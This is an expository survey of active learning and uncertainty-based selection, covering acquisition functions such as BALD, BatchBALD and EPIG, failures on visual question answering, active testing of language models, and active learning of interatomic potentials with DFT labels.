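Some of ADEU's advantage in these robot tests may also come from adding less noise. Here $g$ is 0.2 times a sigmoid function, which is at least 0.5 when $f$ isn't negative, so the spread stays between 0.1 and 0.2. ADEU therefore never stopped exploring completely, but it added less noise than the baseline, which used a constant 0.2. Testing a baseline with a constant 0.1 would help to separate this effect from any benefit of varying the spread.

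Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis also tested a version based on εz-greedy on DeepSea. It solved grids of about 80 by 80, while the best of the other methods struggled above 60 by 60. Repeating one action helps a lot if the same button always moves the boat right, but not if the button varies from cell to cell, as it does in the original DeepSea.

ADEU provably explores efficiently in games where the action with the highest immediate reward always leads to the best next state. Montezuma's Revenge is not such a game, because an agent that opens every door it can to collect points will have no keys left for the last room.

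## Choosing which images to label

Active learning uses similar uncertainty estimates to choose which examples to label. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, measured how many labels this saves on image data. Most earlier work had used data with only a few dimensions, partly because neural networks needed large amounts of data. Gal and colleagues used a neural network and estimated its uncertainty with dropout.

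The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit. In each of 100 rounds, the program obtained labels for the ten highest-scoring images in a fixed pool and retrained the network from scratch. Choosing from a fixed set of candidates is called *pool-based* active learning. The main comparison changed only the acquisition function.

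### Scores from one prediction

The simplest acquisition functions need only a model's class probabilities. Lewis and Gale proposed this approach, known as *uncertainty sampling*, in 1994 for classifying text. *Least confidence* picks the image with the highest $1-\max_c p_c$, which is the one whose most probable class has the lowest probability. *Margin* picks the image with the smallest gap between its two most probable classes. *Entropy* picks the image with the highest $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which takes every class into account.

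These rules can select different images. Suppose a model gives one image probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for the digits 1, 7 and 4, and gives another image 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. Margin selects the first image, because the gap between its top two probabilities is smaller (0.01 against 0.17). Least confidence selects the second, because its top probability is lower (0.45 against 0.50). Entropy also selects the second (1.54 bits against 1.07). With only two classes, all three rules rank images in the same order.

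None of them separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A scrawl that even people can't read gets a high score, although its label would teach the model very little.

### Scores from several models

*Query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky published in 1992, trains several models on the same labels and picks the examples on which they disagree. In the same year, MacKay proposed choosing the label with the largest expected information gain about the model's parameters. Houlsby and colleagues popularised MacKay's criterion in 2011 as *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD. For $T$ models, or $T$ runs of one network with dropout, the score is

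$$\text{BALD}(x)=\underbrace{H\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right]}_{\text{entropy of the average prediction}}-\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H[p_t]}_{\text{average entropy}}$$

where $p_t$ is the prediction of model $t$. This is the epistemic term from the formula that splits total entropy in two. It needs only predictions, so the program doesn't have to work out how each possible label would change the parameters.

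Here are the scores for three images with two possible labels, using four models:

| Image | Predicted probability of the first label | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 1 bit | 0.14 bit | 0.86 bit |
| C | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 bit | 0.99 bit | 0.01 bit |

Entropy gives these images the same score. BALD picks B, because its label would show that two of the four models are probably wrong. A committee that only counted votes would score B and C equally, since both split the models two against two.

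### Results on digits

Gal and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to reach a given error on the test images, averaging over three repeats of the experiment. *Mean standard deviation*, a less principled score, measures how much the predicted probabilities vary between dropout runs.

| Acquisition function | Labels to 10% error | Labels to 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 120 | 295 |
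| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random selection | 255 | 835 |

BALD needed 60% fewer labels than random selection to reach 5% error. Least confidence did slightly better, possibly because most MNIST digits are easy to read, which leaves little aleatoric uncertainty for BALD to filter out. With three runs, the differences between the top three methods may also be due to chance. Every method used another 100 labelled images to tune the network, so the reduction in total labels was a little smaller than 60%.

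Accuracy also rose more slowly and ended lower when Gal and colleagues switched dropout off at prediction time. This comparison isn't very informative for BALD, because a single fixed network produces no disagreement between runs, so every image scores 0.

After 1,000 labels, random selection had an error of 4.66% and least confidence had 1.64%. The ladder network, a *semi-supervised* method, had reached 0.84% with 1,000 labels by also learning from the 59,000 unlabelled images. Its network was larger, so the comparison isn't exact, but a version closer in design to the least-confidence network also had a slightly lower error, 1.53%.

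### Skin lesions

The second test was closer to real use. It used 900 images of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant, and a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Gal and colleagues set aside 200 images for testing and started with 100 labeled images. That left a pool of 600, only 53 of them malignant, so a random batch of 100 would contain about nine malignant images.

The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. BALD improved AUC faster than random selection did and found more malignant images in each round. Least confidence, the best method on digits, failed here because it gave every image in the pool the same score.

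A network trained on all the available images had an AUC of 0.71 on one test split and 0.75 on the other. Both were lower than BALD's AUC after four rounds, with 500 labels. Gal and colleagues suggest that BALD may have avoided near-identical lesions with conflicting labels, but results varied widely between the two splits.

### How large the saving can be

In some problems, the saving is exponential. Suppose a lesion is malignant if and only if a single measurement is above an unknown threshold. The learner can request a label for the lesion in the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat. If the measurements are spread evenly, seven labels narrow the threshold down to 1/128 of the range, which guarantees an error below 1%. Random selection needs about 100 labels. For an error of 0.1%, the learner needs about 10 labels and random selection needs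 about 1,000. In general, the learner needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ labels to reach error $\varepsilon$, while random selection needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

Freund, Seung and colleagues proved in 1997 that query by committee can achieve this kind of saving for linear classifiers with many measurements. Their proof assumes noise-free labels and evenly distributed inputs.

A small change to the problem can remove most of the benefit. Suppose a lesion is malignant only if its measurement falls in a narrow band containing 1% of the pool. Each benign label rules out only a small part of the range, so the learner may need about 100 labels to find its first malignant lesion. It can then find both edges of the band by halving. Dasgupta showed in 2005 that some linear classifiers are hard to learn for the same reason when the inputs lie on a circle.

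Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman pointed out in 2008 that the number of labels needed to find the band depends on its width, not on the target error. So if the target error is small enough, the saving in labels becomes exponential again. The learner can't determine in advance how many labels the search will take, and finding no malignant lesions doesn't prove that there are none.

If experts mislabel 10% of lesions at random, the learner can request labels for several lesions near each midpoint and go by the majority. This takes more labels but preserves the exponential saving. The problem is harder if labels near the threshold are almost random. Castro and Nowak's 2008 analysis covers the case in which the chance of malignancy rises steadily through 50% at the threshold. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error, active learning then needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels,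 and random selection needs $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$. For $\varepsilon=1\%$, that is 100 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants.

On MNIST, reducing error from 10% to 5% took 190 additional labels with BALD and 580 with random selection. BALD's advantage therefore grew as the error target became stricter, though two points aren't enough to show whether it grew exponentially.

### Near-copies in the same batch

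Gal and colleagues labelled the ten highest-scoring images at once, because retraining after every label would take too long. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) showed that this can waste labels on near-copies. Suppose the pool also contains a near-copy of image B, and an image D for which the four models predict 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. B and its copy have BALD scores of 0.86 bit each, and D has a score of 0.71 bit, so a program that picks the top two takes B and its copy.

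The copy will almost certainly have the same label as B, so the two labels together give only 0.96 bit of information about which model is right. The labels of B and D together give 1.57 bits, because B separates models 1 and 2 from models 3 and 4, while D separates models 1 and 3 from models 2 and 4.

BatchBALD scores the whole batch by its joint information gain:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta)$$

A pool of 10,000 images contains about $10^{33}$ possible batches of ten, far too many to compare. BatchBALD therefore builds the batch one image at a time, always adding the image that increases the joint score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the resulting batch has at least 63% of the highest possible joint score, assuming the scores are calculated exactly.

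To test the effect of duplicate images, the BatchBALD paper tripled the MNIST training set by repeating every image and adding a little noise. BALD did worse than random selection on this set, while BatchBALD still did well. Even without added copies, BALD didn't beat random selection on EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, but BatchBALD did.

On ordinary MNIST, Kirsch and colleagues needed a median of 250 labels to reach 5% error with BALD and 200 with BatchBALD. Gal and colleagues had needed 335 with BALD. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the 85-label difference between the two BALD results to changes in the network, its settings and the way they retrained it. Those changes saved more labels than switching from BALD to BatchBALD, which saved 50.

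*Core-set* selection, which Sener and Savarese published in 2018, avoids picking duplicate images without using uncertainty. It represents each image by the features a network has learned, then repeatedly picks the image that is furthest from its nearest already chosen image. It risks picking outliers that resemble nothing else in the pool.

BADGE, a 2020 method by Ash and colleagues, selects a varied batch of images with uncertain predictions. For each image, it assumes the network's prediction is correct and calculates the *gradient*, the change that training on that label would make to the last layer. The gradient is longer for less confident predictions, and its direction depends on the image's features. With two classes and equally large features, a 50% prediction gives a gradient 25 times as long as a 98% prediction. BADGE then picks images whose gradients are long and point in different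 directions. But it uses only one prediction per image, so, like entropy, it can't distinguish an unreadable image from an unfamiliar one.

### Information that doesn't help

A varied batch can still be useless for the task, because BALD scores inputs on all the information their labels would give about the parameters, including parameters that affect only predictions the model will never need to make. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a Gaussian process that must predict values between 0 and 1.

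Suppose the process has a prior standard deviation of 1, the measurement noise is also 1, and there is already one measurement at 0.5. Measuring again at 0.5 would have a BALD score of 0.29 bit, while measuring at 10 would score 0.50 bit. BALD would therefore select 10, even though a measurement there would reveal practically nothing about the values between 0 and 1. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that a series of distant measurements can have an arbitrarily high BALD score while providing almost no information about the predictions that matter.

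Their alternative, *expected predictive information gain* or EPIG, measures how much a new label would reduce uncertainty about the label of a random input from the task:

$$\text{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\left[I(y;y_*\mid x,x_*)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $y$ is its unknown label, $x_*$ is an input from the task, and $y_*$ is that input's label. Suppose every image in the task gets the same four predictions as image B. Then B's label has an EPIG of 0.76 bit. D's label has an EPIG of 0, despite its BALD score of 0.71 bit, because knowing it doesn't help separate models 1 and 2 from models 3 and 4.

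*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) also used the name EPIG and traced the criterion to MacKay, who called it "mean marginal information gain" in 1992.

With BALD, a larger pool can make the final model worse, because the pool is more likely to contain strange inputs that BALD scores highly. In a two-dimensional test with 100,000 candidates, BALD did much worse than random selection, while EPIG did well. Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested the methods on telling 1s from 7s, using a pool that contained all ten digits and labelling every other digit "neither". EPIG beat BALD by a wide margin on this task, and by a smaller margin when every digit in the pool was relevant.

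EPIG needs a sample of task inputs, which may not be available. In the MNIST tests, it still did well when Bickford Smith and colleagues drew this sample from the pool, even when most of the pool was irrelevant to the task. In classification, EPIG also takes more computation than BALD because it compares each candidate with many task inputs.

### Starting from a pretrained network

A network trained from scratch uses up labels learning what images generally look like, which it could learn from unlabelled images. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024) therefore use unlabelled images to train an *encoder*, which turns images into features. They then keep the encoder fixed and use the labels to train only a small prediction model on top of it.

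Using a small model with a fixed encoder also makes the scores more reliable. BALD and EPIG assume that the model will update exactly as Bayesian theory prescribes, which is more realistic for a small model than for a whole network. With networks trained from scratch on ten MNIST labels, dropout and ensembles classed much of the uncertainty as irreducible, but that uncertainty disappeared after 10,000 labels. The fixed encoder also cut the average time per round on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 42 minutes to 29 seconds.

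Pretraining improves random selection too, so active learning may have less to gain. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite four studies from 2019 to 2021 in which no acquisition function reliably beat random selection in image classification once the models had learned from unlabelled data. They suggest this is because researchers often use carefully curated pools, in which almost any random image is useful, and because tests of Bayesian methods have mostly used BALD.

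In their own MNIST tests, BALD clearly beat random selection with only two of four combinations of encoder and prediction model, while EPIG's advantage was more consistent. They also compared methods on sorting ImageNet photographs into ten groups, such as birds and trucks, plus "other", and EPIG led to higher accuracy than BALD, random selection and six other methods, including BADGE and core-set selection.

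In *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (2024), Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues used a much larger encoder, DINOv2, and trained only a linear classifier on its features. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each method chose 100 images per round. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. PowerBALD adds randomness to BALD's choices so that it picks fewer similar images.

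| Method | 400 labels | 800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| Entropy | 78.8% | 84.0% |
| Core-set | 81.9% | 84.5% |
| BALD | 82.1% | 86.3% |
| Margin | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| BADGE | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| PowerBALD | 85.2% | 88.8% |

Entropy did worse than random selection and BADGE did better, but by 800 labels the best methods in the table were only 2.4 percentage points ahead of random selection. TypiClust, which groups the images into clusters and picks typical ones, was the most accurate after 400 labels, at 86.8%.

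The choice of the first 100 images made a much larger difference. All the methods in the table started with the images closest to the centres of 100 clusters, which gave an accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 48.0% for random images. Most of this advantage had disappeared by 800 labels. The clustering used no uncertainty estimate, since there was no trained classifier yet. Gupte and colleagues' own method, DropQuery, starts from cluster centres, then uses dropout to find uncertain images and picks a varied subset of them. They report that it beat earlier methods on a range of datasets, including medical images.

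*Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) still uses a fixed encoder, training a linear classifier on DINOv2 features with guidance from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Because the features never change, any improvement must come from the choice of images.

Some of the largest recent reductions in labeling are in text classification. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM on a Budget*, use a large language model instead of a person to label texts for a smaller classifier. Their method goes through the texts in random order and accepts each one with a probability that rises with the classifier's uncertainty, so it doesn't have to score the whole pool in every round and still selects some texts the classifier is already confident about. They report needing up to 80% fewer labels than random selection, but this is the best case across several datasets and five types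 of classifier.

*When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to *tabular foundation models*, pretrained networks that take a table of labelled examples as input and predict the label of a new row without retraining. The program adds a candidate to the table with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions for the task change. This avoids the mismatch between the update EPIG assumes and the one training produces, because the program observes the model's actual response to each label. The score still depends on the model's own label probabilities, so the program can still choose poorly if the model is badly calibrated.

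## When the most uncertain questions teach little: visual question answering

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a photograph, such as "What is the word on the wall?" Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested whether active learning could reduce the number of labelled questions such a system needs. No method they tried was reliably better than random selection.

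They used four datasets. VQA-2 has about 400,000 training questions written by people and 3,130 possible answers. GQA has about 900,000 synthetic questions and 1,842 possible answers. They also took two small sets from VQA-2, one about sports and one about food, to check whether the large number of answers was the obstacle. Each small set has 4,000 to 5,000 questions and 20 possible answers. Their five models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large network pretrained on images and text.

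The experiments compared seven acquisition functions with random selection: least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over dropout runs, BALD, and three versions of core-set selection, which compared images, wording or both. Each run began with between 5% and 50% of the pool labelled, and each round added another 10%.

On the sports questions, least-confidence selection did slightly better than random selection with one small network. The other methods matched random selection or did worse. With LXMERT, the active methods did worse than random selection. Results on VQA-2 and GQA were similar.

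Karamcheti and colleagues tested three common explanations for why active learning did not beat random selection. The first was that the initial model was too poor to choose well. A larger starting set helped a little, but still no method beat random selection. The second was that the methods chose near-copies, but core-set selection, which avoids them, did no better. The third was that the uncertainty estimates were poor. Bayesian scores from dropout also failed, but dropout's estimates can be poor, so this is weaker evidence about whether better estimates would help.

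### Questions the models never learned

To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it gave to each correct answer as training went on. For 25–30% of the questions, this probability was low and hardly changed. Wrong labels were too rare to explain so many failures. In random samples of these questions, every one from VQA-2 required outside knowledge, such as what a car's emblem stands for, or reading text in the image. Every one from GQA was ambiguous ("What is on the shelf?", when the shelf holds several things) or required several steps of reasoning.

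Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups *collective outliers*. Least confidence and entropy select them because the model's predictions for them stay uncertain. BALD selects them because the predictions differ between dropout runs. Core-set selection selects them because the network never learns useful features for them, so they still look different from the labelled questions.

The noisy television, whose next picture was random, trapped curious agents in a similar way. The word on the wall isn't random, so a model that could read would learn from the question, but more labels of this kind don't reduce the uncertainty of a model that can't. How much a model learns from a label therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

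VQA-2 contains at least 100,000 of these questions, enough to fill more than two rounds of 40,000 labels each. The active methods requested a large share of them early and concentrated on easier questions only once the hard ones began to run out. Random selection took them only in proportion to their share of the pool, so at least 70% of its labels went to questions the model could learn.

Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the questions with the lowest product of average probability and variability. When they removed half of the pool, active learning was up to two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still when they removed 10%.

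This is good evidence that the outliers caused much of the failure, although removing half of the pool also removed many other questions. Removing questions this way isn't a practical remedy, because the ranking required the correct answer to every question. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise unlearnable questions from the labels collected so far, and updating it after each round. They also acknowledge that active learning had worked well on narrower tasks, such as recognising digits or sorting texts by topic.

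### Data chosen by one model and used by another

Labelled data often stay in use longer than the model that selected them. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested what happens when a different model, the *successor*, trains on the same data. The text classifiers were a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM). The table shows the LSTM's accuracy after training on 20% of the pool, averaged over ten runs. The active learners selected texts by uncertainty.

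| Task | Random selection | Chosen by SVM | Chosen by CNN | Chosen by the LSTM itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| Objective or subjective statements | 86.7% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Types of question | 71.5% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Customer reviews | 68.0% | 66.6% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

The LSTM did worse with data selected by another model than with random data in 7 of 8 cases. The other two classifiers did better with data selected by another model than with random data in 9 of 16 cases. With data selected by the same model that was trained on it, results were better than with random data in 10 of 12 cases, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points.

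Transfer worked much better in *named-entity recognition*, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in text. All the transferred data matched or beat randomly selected data on this task. On one dataset, a neural network did slightly better with data selected using a simpler model than with data selected using the network itself. Defenders of active learning can therefore argue that the problem depends on the task.

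But the problem persists with newer models. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that BERT and ELECTRA, two pretrained language models of similar size, are not interchangeable as selectors, even on one of the named-entity datasets that Lowell and colleagues used. Similar size is therefore not enough to make one model a good substitute for another, though this doesn't mean the transferred data were worse than random data.

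Lowell and colleagues also point out that it is hard to check whether active learning is working on a new task, because a fair comparison needs a second, randomly selected set of labels. Collecting that set requires the extra labeling that active learning was supposed to avoid. Users therefore have to rely on earlier benchmarks, so the choice of baseline in those benchmarks matters a great deal.

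### A stronger random baseline for medical scans

In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) studied this on three-dimensional medical scans. The task is *segmentation*, in which a specialist outlines organs or tumours and a network learns to do the same. The program requests labels for small blocks of a scan. Most of a scan is usually background, so plain random selection often picks blocks with nothing to outline.

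Lüth and colleagues made a stronger baseline by centring about two-thirds of the blocks on a randomly chosen structure or its border, and picking the rest completely at random. A person could do this without a model, because finding an organ is much easier than outlining it. Only one of the eight earlier studies they reviewed had tested an improved random baseline.

The experiments compared five active methods on four datasets, each with three labelling budgets. All five beat plain random selection. Only entropy won more often than it lost against the stronger baseline, and only by a small margin.

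Results varied by dataset. On scans with 15 different organs, the active methods generally did worse, and sometimes their models failed completely on small organs such as the adrenal glands. Lüth and colleagues think the methods kept selecting similar blocks from other organs. On kidney tumours, active learning did better than the stronger baseline, which had shown the network too few kinds of background, so that the network marked structures where there were none.

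Counting blocks can also exaggerate the saving. Entropy tended to pick blocks full of structures, which take longer to outline, so fewer blocks may not mean less work. However, although the stronger baseline did best early on, most active methods had overtaken it by the end of a run.

### When there are too few labels to judge uncertainty

With very few labels, a model's uncertainty estimates can be as poor as its predictions. Active learning may then do worse than random selection, a failure called the *cold-start* problem. In the nnActive study, BALD and entropy were among the worst methods on three of the four datasets at the smallest budget, mainly because they selected similar blocks. Adding random noise to the scores made the choices more varied and more reliable. At larger budgets, less noise worked better, but the best amount varied greatly between datasets.

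Smaller batches usually helped but required more rounds of training. Training for 500 passes instead of 200 led to better choices, which raised the final score by 0.15 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, beyond the direct benefit of longer training. A poorly trained network can therefore make active learning look worse than it is. In *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić (2025) also reports better and more stable results from combining active learning with fine-tuning that updates only a small set of parameters.

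*Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026) presents ClaSP PE, a method designed for these problems. It divides 66% of the labels equally between the structures the model predicts, so that small organs are included, and uses ordinary entropy to choose the rest. It also adds noise that shrinks by a factor of 100 during the run. In the first round, a block with twice another's score has only a two-in-three chance of ranking above it, but by the end it almost always does.

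ClaSP PE was the only method that generally beat the stronger random baselines across 24 combinations of dataset, budget and block size. The same group designed the benchmark and the method, which risked fitting one to the other. They therefore tested the method on four new datasets, with settings chosen by rules fixed in advance, and report that its advantage held.

### Correcting for a selected sample

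Examples chosen for their uncertainty are also unrepresentative. This can be useful in training, as in the search for a threshold, but it makes a simple average over them a misleading measure of how well a model performs.

Suppose a tester wants to know a model's error rate on 1,000 questions but can check only 100. The model gets 10% of the 900 easy questions wrong and 60% of the 100 hard ones. That makes 90 + 60 = 150 errors, or 15%. The tester uses uncertainty to separate easy from hard questions, then checks 50 of each at random. On average, this finds 5 + 30 = 35 errors, so the error rate appears to be 35%.

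*Importance weighting* corrects this. Each easy question had a 50 in 900 chance of selection, so each one checked should count as 18 questions. Each hard question had a 50 in 100 chance, so it should count as two. The estimate is then

$$\frac{5\times18+30\times2}{1000}=15\%$$

In general, if $\pi_i$ is the probability of checking question $i$, $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on it (here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise) and $S$ is the set of questions checked, the estimate for a pool of $N$ questions is

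$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

Question $i$ adds $\ell_i/\pi_i$ to the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore $\pi_i\times\ell_i/\pi_i=\ell_i$, the same as if the tester had checked every question. This works only if every question has a known chance of selection above zero. A program that always takes the highest-scoring questions gives the others no chance, and no weight can correct for their absence.

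Removing the bias doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate. In this example, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 100 questions picked at random. The weighted estimate varies more because the tester checked too few easy questions, and each error among them counts 18 times. Checking 85 easy questions and 15 hard ones would lower the standard deviation to 3.0. This split follows *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the loss within it.

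### Testing language models with fewer labels

*Active testing* uses these ideas to estimate a model's performance from a small number of labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict where the tested model is likely to have a high loss. The surrogate gets a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. The program then picks texts at random, giving a higher probability to those with a higher predicted loss. It corrects the estimate with a version of importance weighting that accounts for the pool shrinking after each choice.

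They tested this on four text-classification datasets with different versions of Llama 2. The estimation error was typically 32% lower than with uniform random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even when the tested model was ten times as large, so choosing the data with a different model was much less of a problem here than in training.

The method did badly in one case, when the larger surrogate guided a test of the larger model on movie-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced this to many wrong labels. If the surrogate is confident about a mislabelled sentence, that sentence is unlikely to be selected, but when it is, its large loss gets a large weight.

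Active testing is harder when models write longer answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that straightforward extensions of Berrada and colleagues' method did no better than uniform sampling. Word-by-word entropy counts different phrasings of the same answer as uncertainty. Large weights also caused problems when the surrogate's uncertainty was low on questions that were difficult for the tested model.

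Liu and colleagues instead have the surrogate answer each question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. They sort the questions into five groups by this difference, then take somewhat larger samples from groups where the answers disagree more. A constant in their formula keeps any question's chance of selection within about 1.7 times that of any other, apart from rounding, so no single answer can get an extreme weight. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

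### Finding the best model

Someone choosing between models may not need to know each one's exact score. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents Select-LLM, a method that chooses questions by their expected information gain about which model is best. In practice, it picks the question on which the models still likely to be best give the least similar answers, since a question they all answer identically can't help tell them apart.

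In tests on 23 existing datasets with 156 models in total, Select-LLM needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model. Random selection was never the strongest competitor, so the savings against it should be at least as large. On VQAv2, a version of the visual question answering data on which active learning had failed in training, Select-LLM needed 38% fewer labels than the strongest competitor to find a model within 0.1% of the best score. When choosing among models, a question that many get wrong can still be useful if it shows which ones get it right.

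Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, address a harder version in which questions arrive one at a time. The program requests each label with some probability, which is higher when the models disagree and when the best one is still unclear. It divides each observed loss by that probability, so a loss observed with a 10% chance counts ten times. A minimum probability, which falls over time, keeps these weights from becoming too large too soon. In tests on ten datasets with more than 130 models, the method needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than its competitors.

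## Choosing which atomic configurations to compute

Active learning has a better record in computational chemistry and materials science, where a computer calculates each label. The usual task is to speed up *molecular dynamics*, which simulates how atoms move. At each step, the program calculates the force on every atom and moves the atoms slightly. A step typically covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second).

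Accurate forces come from quantum mechanics, usually through an approximation called *density functional theory*, or DFT. Even for about 30 aluminium atoms, one DFT calculation can take over a minute on a 32-core machine. Simulating a nanosecond takes a million of these calculations, or about two years of computing. An *interatomic potential* is a much faster model that predicts the energy of a *configuration* (an arrangement of atoms) and the forces that follow from that energy. Researchers can train one on DFT results, with each calculation providing a label.

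The program usually creates candidate configurations by running simulations with the current model, rather than drawing them from a fixed pool. The model's errors therefore affect which configurations become candidates.

### The loop

Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, survey more than seventy studies, many of which use a version of this loop:

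1. Train a model on a small set of DFT calculations.
2. Run a simulation with the model's forces.
3. Estimate the model's uncertainty about the configurations that come up.
4. If the uncertainty passes a threshold, calculate the true forces with DFT.
5. Add the results to the training data, retrain the model and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the uncertainty stays below the threshold. In *on-the-fly* learning, the program checks the uncertainty at every step and pauses the simulation for each DFT calculation. Other programs let the simulations finish and then choose a batch of configurations.

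### A committee with two thresholds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, used the batch approach. Their program trains an ensemble of four neural networks, which chemists usually call a committee. For each recorded configuration, the program calculates

$$\epsilon=\max_i\sqrt{\left\langle\left\|F_i-\langle F_i\rangle\right\|^2\right\rangle}$$

where $F_i$ is the predicted force on atom $i$ and the angle brackets mean an average over the four networks. The score is therefore the disagreement about the most disputed atom. Suppose the networks agree on the direction of a force and put its size at 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å, the usual unit at this scale). Their deviation is 0.14.

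In a test on copper, the program sent configurations scoring between 0.05 and 0.20 to DFT, up to a limit per round. It treated the model's predictions for configurations scoring below 0.05 as accurate enough. It discarded configurations scoring above 0.20 because they were probably unphysical, with atoms too close together, for example. Such configurations are common in early rounds, when a poor model is driving the simulation.

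Over 48 rounds, the program sampled 25 million configurations and labelled 7,646, or 0.03%. The final model predicted 0.99 eV for the energy needed to create a *vacancy* (a missing atom), compared with 1.02 eV from DFT. Its predictions for copper in a diamond structure were also close to DFT's, although the program had not deliberately explored that structure.

The 0.03% figure makes the saving look larger than it is. The program recorded a configuration every 20 femtoseconds, and *Enhanced Representation-Based Sampling for the Efficient Generation of Data Sets* (2026) points out that successive steps of a simulation are highly correlated, so there would have been little reason to label all 25 million. Zhang and colleagues did not test how well 7,646 randomly chosen configurations would have worked.

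### Gaussian-process error bars

*On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019) uses a Gaussian process instead of a committee. Its method, FLARE, pauses the simulation when the epistemic uncertainty of any force exceeds a threshold, then runs DFT on the whole configuration and adds the most uncertain atoms to the training data.

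FLARE sets its threshold at one or two times the model's *noise*, the error that remains even in familiar configurations. This noise comes from simplifications in the model, such as ignoring distant atoms. It isn't really aleatoric, because repeating a DFT calculation gives practically the same forces. Tying the threshold to the noise stops the program from requesting labels to reach an accuracy the model can't achieve.

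In one test, the program simulated 32 aluminium atoms for 10 picoseconds and melted them halfway through. It needed fewer than 50 DFT calculations for the solid, then requested many more just after the aluminium melted. The liquid was harder to model, so the noise and the threshold rose, and the total number of calculations stayed below 100.

FLARE also learned a model of silver iodide from 39 DFT calculations on 48 atoms. Vandermause and colleagues then used the model to simulate 10,976 atoms. In the simulation, the silver atoms began to move freely between 400 and 450 kelvin. In experiments, this transition occurs at 420 kelvin. Simulating a nanosecond of vacancy movement in aluminium took 68.8 hours including training, over 300 times faster than running DFT at every step.

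The table shows results for five other materials. The last column is the typical force error divided by the 95th-percentile force magnitude.

| Material | DFT calculations | Atoms added per calculation | Force error (eV/Å) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 107 | 1 | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Silicon | 133 | 5 | 0.077 | 5.0% |
| Aluminium oxide | 16 | 30 | 0.14 | 7.6% |
| Nickel titanium | 18 | 10 | 0.10 | 10.4% |
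| Boron nitride | 237 | 1 | 0.092 | 2.9% |

The number of DFT calculations depends partly on how many atoms the program adds each time. Adding more atoms makes better use of each calculation but slows down the Gaussian process.

Vandermause and colleagues compared active and random selection of atoms on a five-element alloy. Both methods used the same 39 configurations and took 20 atoms from each. Choosing the most uncertain atoms led to lower errors, but it didn't reduce the number of DFT calculations, because one calculation gives the forces on every atom in a configuration.

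FLARE's error bars also have an upper limit. When Vandermause and colleagues moved atoms by more than about 20% of the crystal's repeat distance, the error bar was almost at that limit and the true error was much larger. An error bar near the limit can still trigger a DFT calculation, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

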